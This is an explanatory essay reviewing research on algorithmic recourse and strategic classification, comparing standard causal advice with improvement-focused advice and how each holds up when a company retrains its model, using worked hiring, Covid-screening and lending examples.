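In the hiring simulation, standard causal recourse recommended only that people improve their GitHub profiles, and none of them became qualified. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience, which took about 100 times as much effort. That ratio depends on the cost function chosen for the simulation, which treats one level of education as equal in effort to 50,000 commits.

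The second-to-last column shows how often other models, fitted to the same data and about equally accurate, would accept the same people. König and colleagues conclude that gaming is less likely to work after a refit, but the table only weakly supports this. Gaming is impossible in the first simulation, yet a third of the standard advice failed with the other models. In the Covid simulation, nearly all the standard advice was gaming, and 99% of it still worked. A more likely explanation for most of the failures is that standard advice takes people only just past the threshold, while a 95% chance of improvement usually requires a score well above it.

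Refitting a model to the same data is also a much milder test than retraining it on people who have followed the advice. In a smaller Covid example, a hospital admits visitors whom its model predicts to be free of the virus. The model uses vaccination and symptoms, and in practice admits everyone without symptoms. Standard causal recourse tells people with symptoms to suppress them, for instance with cough drops. The model is correct for about 95% of visitors before the advice, but for only about 5% of those who follow it. After retraining on equal numbers of visitors from before and after the advice, the model also requires vaccination, so by the example's equations only about 13% of the people who took cough drops would still get in.

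### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

The study of how people change their features in response to a classifier is called strategic classification. Much of the early work treated every such change as gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, defined the improvement that a classifier encourages as

> average outcome after people respond − average outcome before

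If this is positive, the classifier encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

Whether an action counts as gaming depends on the causal graph. In one hiring example, applicants contribute more to open-source software. This makes them better engineers if contributing is good practice, but not if it is only something that good engineers tend to do. Data on only contributions and skill may fit both explanations.

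Checking whether the classifier uses effects of the outcome isn't enough either. Miller and colleagues show that a classifier based only on an effect can encourage improvement if people find it easier to change the effect and a cause together than the effect alone. For example, a company that looked only at commits might lead people to take programming courses if the coursework made commits easier to produce.

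Their main theorem states that designing a classifier that encourages improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal graph. Suppose a procedure always finds such a classifier or reports that none exists. Running it on a case where people can change only their commits would show whether commits affect skill.

The same applies to advice, and König and colleagues assume that the adviser already knows the causal graph. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), which also studies settings where changing a feature can change the outcome, describes the literature as still far from being usable in real social settings.

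### Advice that changes the model

If many people follow the same advice, they change the data the company will use to retrain its model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* studies whether the advice still works after retraining. Advice is performatively valid if the retrained model accepts everyone whose features the original model would have accepted, whatever share of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice. This definition assumes that both models are as accurate as their features allow.

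The first result is that advice is valid if, among people who end up with the same features, knowing what action someone took (if any) doesn't help predict whether they are qualified. The relation between features and outcome is unchanged for people who did nothing. If the action adds no information, the same relation holds for people who acted, so adding them to the training data changes nothing at the points the original model accepted.

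Theorem 5.2 then shows that, without hidden confounding, there are only two ways in which advice can fail this test:

- The action changes an effect of the outcome, such as commits.
- The original decision or the choice of action depended on an effect of the outcome.

The proof uses a graph with two copies of each variable, one from before the action and one from after. The company observes the new values of the outcome's causes, which blocks the route between the action and the new outcome that runs through those causes. All the remaining routes involve effects of the outcome.

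The hiring example shows the first problem. Before anyone gets advice, half of the people with an education of −1 and commits of 1 are qualified. Suppose every refused person with an education of −1 adds just enough commits to reach that profile. Only about 12% of them are qualified, because the original model correctly gave each of them less than a 50% chance of being qualified and adding commits did not change their skill. A model retrained on any mixture of the two groups gives people with this profile less than a 50% chance, so the company again refuses those who added commits.

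The second problem can affect even people who earn a real degree. In the paper's example, 45% of people without a degree are qualified, and they are exactly the ones who are active on GitHub. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, and 55% of them are qualified. The company accepts everyone who is active, so it refuses only people with no degree and no activity. If these people get degrees, just 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of applicants with degrees, the share of those applicants who are qualified drops to about 48%, and after retraining its model, the company refuses everyone with a degree.

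The individual version of improvement-focused recourse would not have recommended the degree to these people, because it would have calculated the 18%. The subpopulation version might have recommended it, because it would have used the 55% for people with degrees in general.

The paper proves that acting only on causes is enough under either of two further conditions. The first is that the background factors for the outcome and its effects are completely new at the second application. The second is that these factors are exactly the same, and that the features reveal the same combination of them before and after the action. Linear models with additive noise meet the second condition. In the hiring example, commits minus education equals the sum of the two background factors at both applications, so the first application adds no further information about them.

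Neither condition covers an applicant whose natural ability stays the same while the other influences on their commits change. For such an applicant, the first refusal would still be evidence of low ability, and retraining the model could count against people who had improved their education.

### Testing advice after retraining

The experiments used five simulations and a set of college admissions data, to which the researchers fitted linear equations. Each dataset had one feature that affected the outcome and one that the outcome affected, and the second was easier to change. One third of the retraining data came from refused people who had followed the advice. The table shows how many percentage points their acceptance rate changed after retraining. For the causal methods, it shows results from the individual versions.

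| Setting | Counterfactual explanations | Standard causal recourse | Improvement-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, additive noise | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplicative noise | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Curved, additive noise | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Curved, multiplicative noise | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College admissions | −81 | −81 | 0 |

This is much stronger evidence against gaming than the earlier refits, because the retrained models learned from people who had gamed. Improvement-focused advice also held up in three simulations that the theorems don't cover. But the size of the drops depends on the set-up. They were fairly small in the curved setting with multiplicative noise, and in practice far fewer people might follow the advice. The researchers also kept everyone's background factors fixed, so they did not test what happens when ability stays stable but circumstances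 change.

### Retraining until the model settles

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* studies what happens if the company keeps retraining. Its model predicts a score w·x, and an action a changes both the features and the real outcome:

> change in features = Gₓᵀa, change in outcome = G_yᵀa

The matrix Gₓ adds up the effects along every path in the causal graph. The adviser recommends the action that maximises

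> predicted score after the action − (1/κ) · aᵀCa

where C describes how hard each change is, and a larger κ means that people can change more. The solution is

> a\* = (κ/2) · C⁻¹Gₓw

After people act, the company retrains on the new features and outcomes, and the process repeats. A model is stable if retraining on the people who responded to it gives the same model again. The paper proves that repeated retraining approaches a stable model if

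> κ < γ / (βΛ)

Here γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the company's loss function (this γ is unrelated to the chance of improvement above), and Λ is larger when effects spread strongly or actions take little effort. If people respond weakly, each round of retraining changes the model less than the one before. Under a further condition on the loss, retraining also ends close to the model with the lowest possible error after people respond.

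The real effect of an action, G_y, affects how the company retrains but is missing from the formula for a\*. The formula therefore still selects actions for their effect on the prediction. An appendix describes an "improvement-constrained" version, but it requires improvement only in the predicted score.

In the hiring example, take κ = 1 and again let education be five times as costly as commits. The original model gives each feature a weight of 0.5, and the advice is to add 0.5 to education and 1.25 to commits. Following it raises the applicant's estimated skill by 1.125 but their real skill by only 0.5. With repeated retraining, the weight on commits falls to about 0.37, while education's stays close to 0.5. The advice is then to add about 0.44 to education and 0.92 to commits, which reduces the gaming but still leaves a lot of it.

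Even this reduction depends on the predictor having no constant term. The formula for a\* doesn't include the person's own features, so everyone gets the same advice. If the company's model had a constant term, retraining would subtract the average exaggeration of 0.625 from everyone's estimate and leave both weights at 0.5. People would then have to keep adding commits to stop their estimates from dropping.

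The experiments used a simulated loan dataset and records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. On the loan data, full retraining converged for small values of κ but not for 5, 10 or 15. On the Taiwan data, it converged within a few rounds for every value tested. The theorem guarantees this only for κ below about 0.00000001, a limit the researchers attribute to its worst-case assumptions. After people acted, stable models had lower error than a model trained without regard to their response, and the advantage grew with κ.

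The paper concludes that accounting for causal responses reduces incentives to game, but none of these measures distinguishes gaming from improvement. The comparison model also didn't account for people's responses at all, so the test doesn't show what the causal part of the method contributes. In the Taiwan data, the "real" outcome was a prediction from the same features.

### Two verdicts on standard causal recourse

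*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* advises companies against standard causal recourse, while *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* argues that causal recourse leads to stable models with less gaming. The papers disagree less than they appear to, because the second changes the company's model as well as the advice.

If a company has reached a stable model, advice based on it will still work after retraining, even if the advice is partly gaming, because the model already accounts for the gaming. Before then, early applicants may get advice that later retraining invalidates. Improvement-focused advice avoids much of this risk even before the model settles, but the company has to know which features cause the outcome. A company that knows this could combine the approaches by replacing the predicted score in the adviser's problem with the real outcome. In the hiring example,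 the advice would then never include extra commits.

### Applicants who only want to be accepted

An applicant may not care whether they become a better engineer, as long as they get the interview. From that applicant's point of view, a company that knows about the easy route but recommends a degree is being paternalistic. König and colleagues acknowledge that standard causal recourse requires less effort, and that gaming may be justified if the model's task is morally questionable. Miller and colleagues note that the word "gaming" usually reflects the point of view of whoever runs the system. They cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that influencing a decision about oneself can be a legitimate form of control.

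*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that recourse usually begins after someone else has chosen the target, such as credit or employment. So "improvement" means improvement in whatever the company chose to predict.

The objection is particularly strong for people the model rejected by mistake. Of the applicants with −1 on both features, 8% are already qualified. For them, adding commits would correct the model's error, while getting a degree could waste years.

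König and colleagues reply that advice is useful for planning only if it stays valid or comes with a clear expiry date. If the company promises to honour advice to add commits, it must accept people it knows are probably unqualified. If it makes no promise, the applicant may do the work and then find that the model has changed. This is a good argument against giving such advice to everybody, but a weaker one against giving it to one person who can add the commits tonight and reapply tomorrow, since a single applicant hardly affects retraining.

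Acceptance without improvement can also hurt people. A visitor who hides Covid symptoms may infect patients, and a borrower who gets a loan they can't repay may end up worse off than if the lender had refused. The harm is less obvious in hiring, where an unsuitable applicant might lose only an afternoon at an interview.

König and colleagues recommend giving people who think the decision is wrong explanations as well as advice. These explanations can include things a person can't change, such as their country of origin. In the same way, the company could tell applicants that commits affected its decision but recommend only education. Some applicants would still game the model, but they would be choosing to do so themselves.

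Advice that brings real improvement can still be against an applicant's interests. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (Olckers and Walsh, 2023) discusses a programme for Apple's credit card that invites some refused applicants to take steps such as paying on time and reducing debt. One applicant had four months to cut their credit card debt from over $4,000 to under $670. Olckers and Walsh show that a lender with such a programme may also require it of people it would otherwise have accepted immediately.

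Suppose a lender gains 1 from a good borrower and loses 1 from a bad one. Without a programme, it accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being good. It then introduces a programme that 80% of good borrowers and 50% of bad ones would complete, and that makes each person who completes it worth 0.1 more to the lender. The lender now does best by refusing people below about 34%, requiring the programme between 34% and 82%, and accepting people above that. Applicants between 34% and 50% gain a chance of a loan, but those between 50% and 82% must complete the programme to get a loan they would have got without it before. Making the programme more productive may not help them, because the lender may respond by making the requirement stricter.
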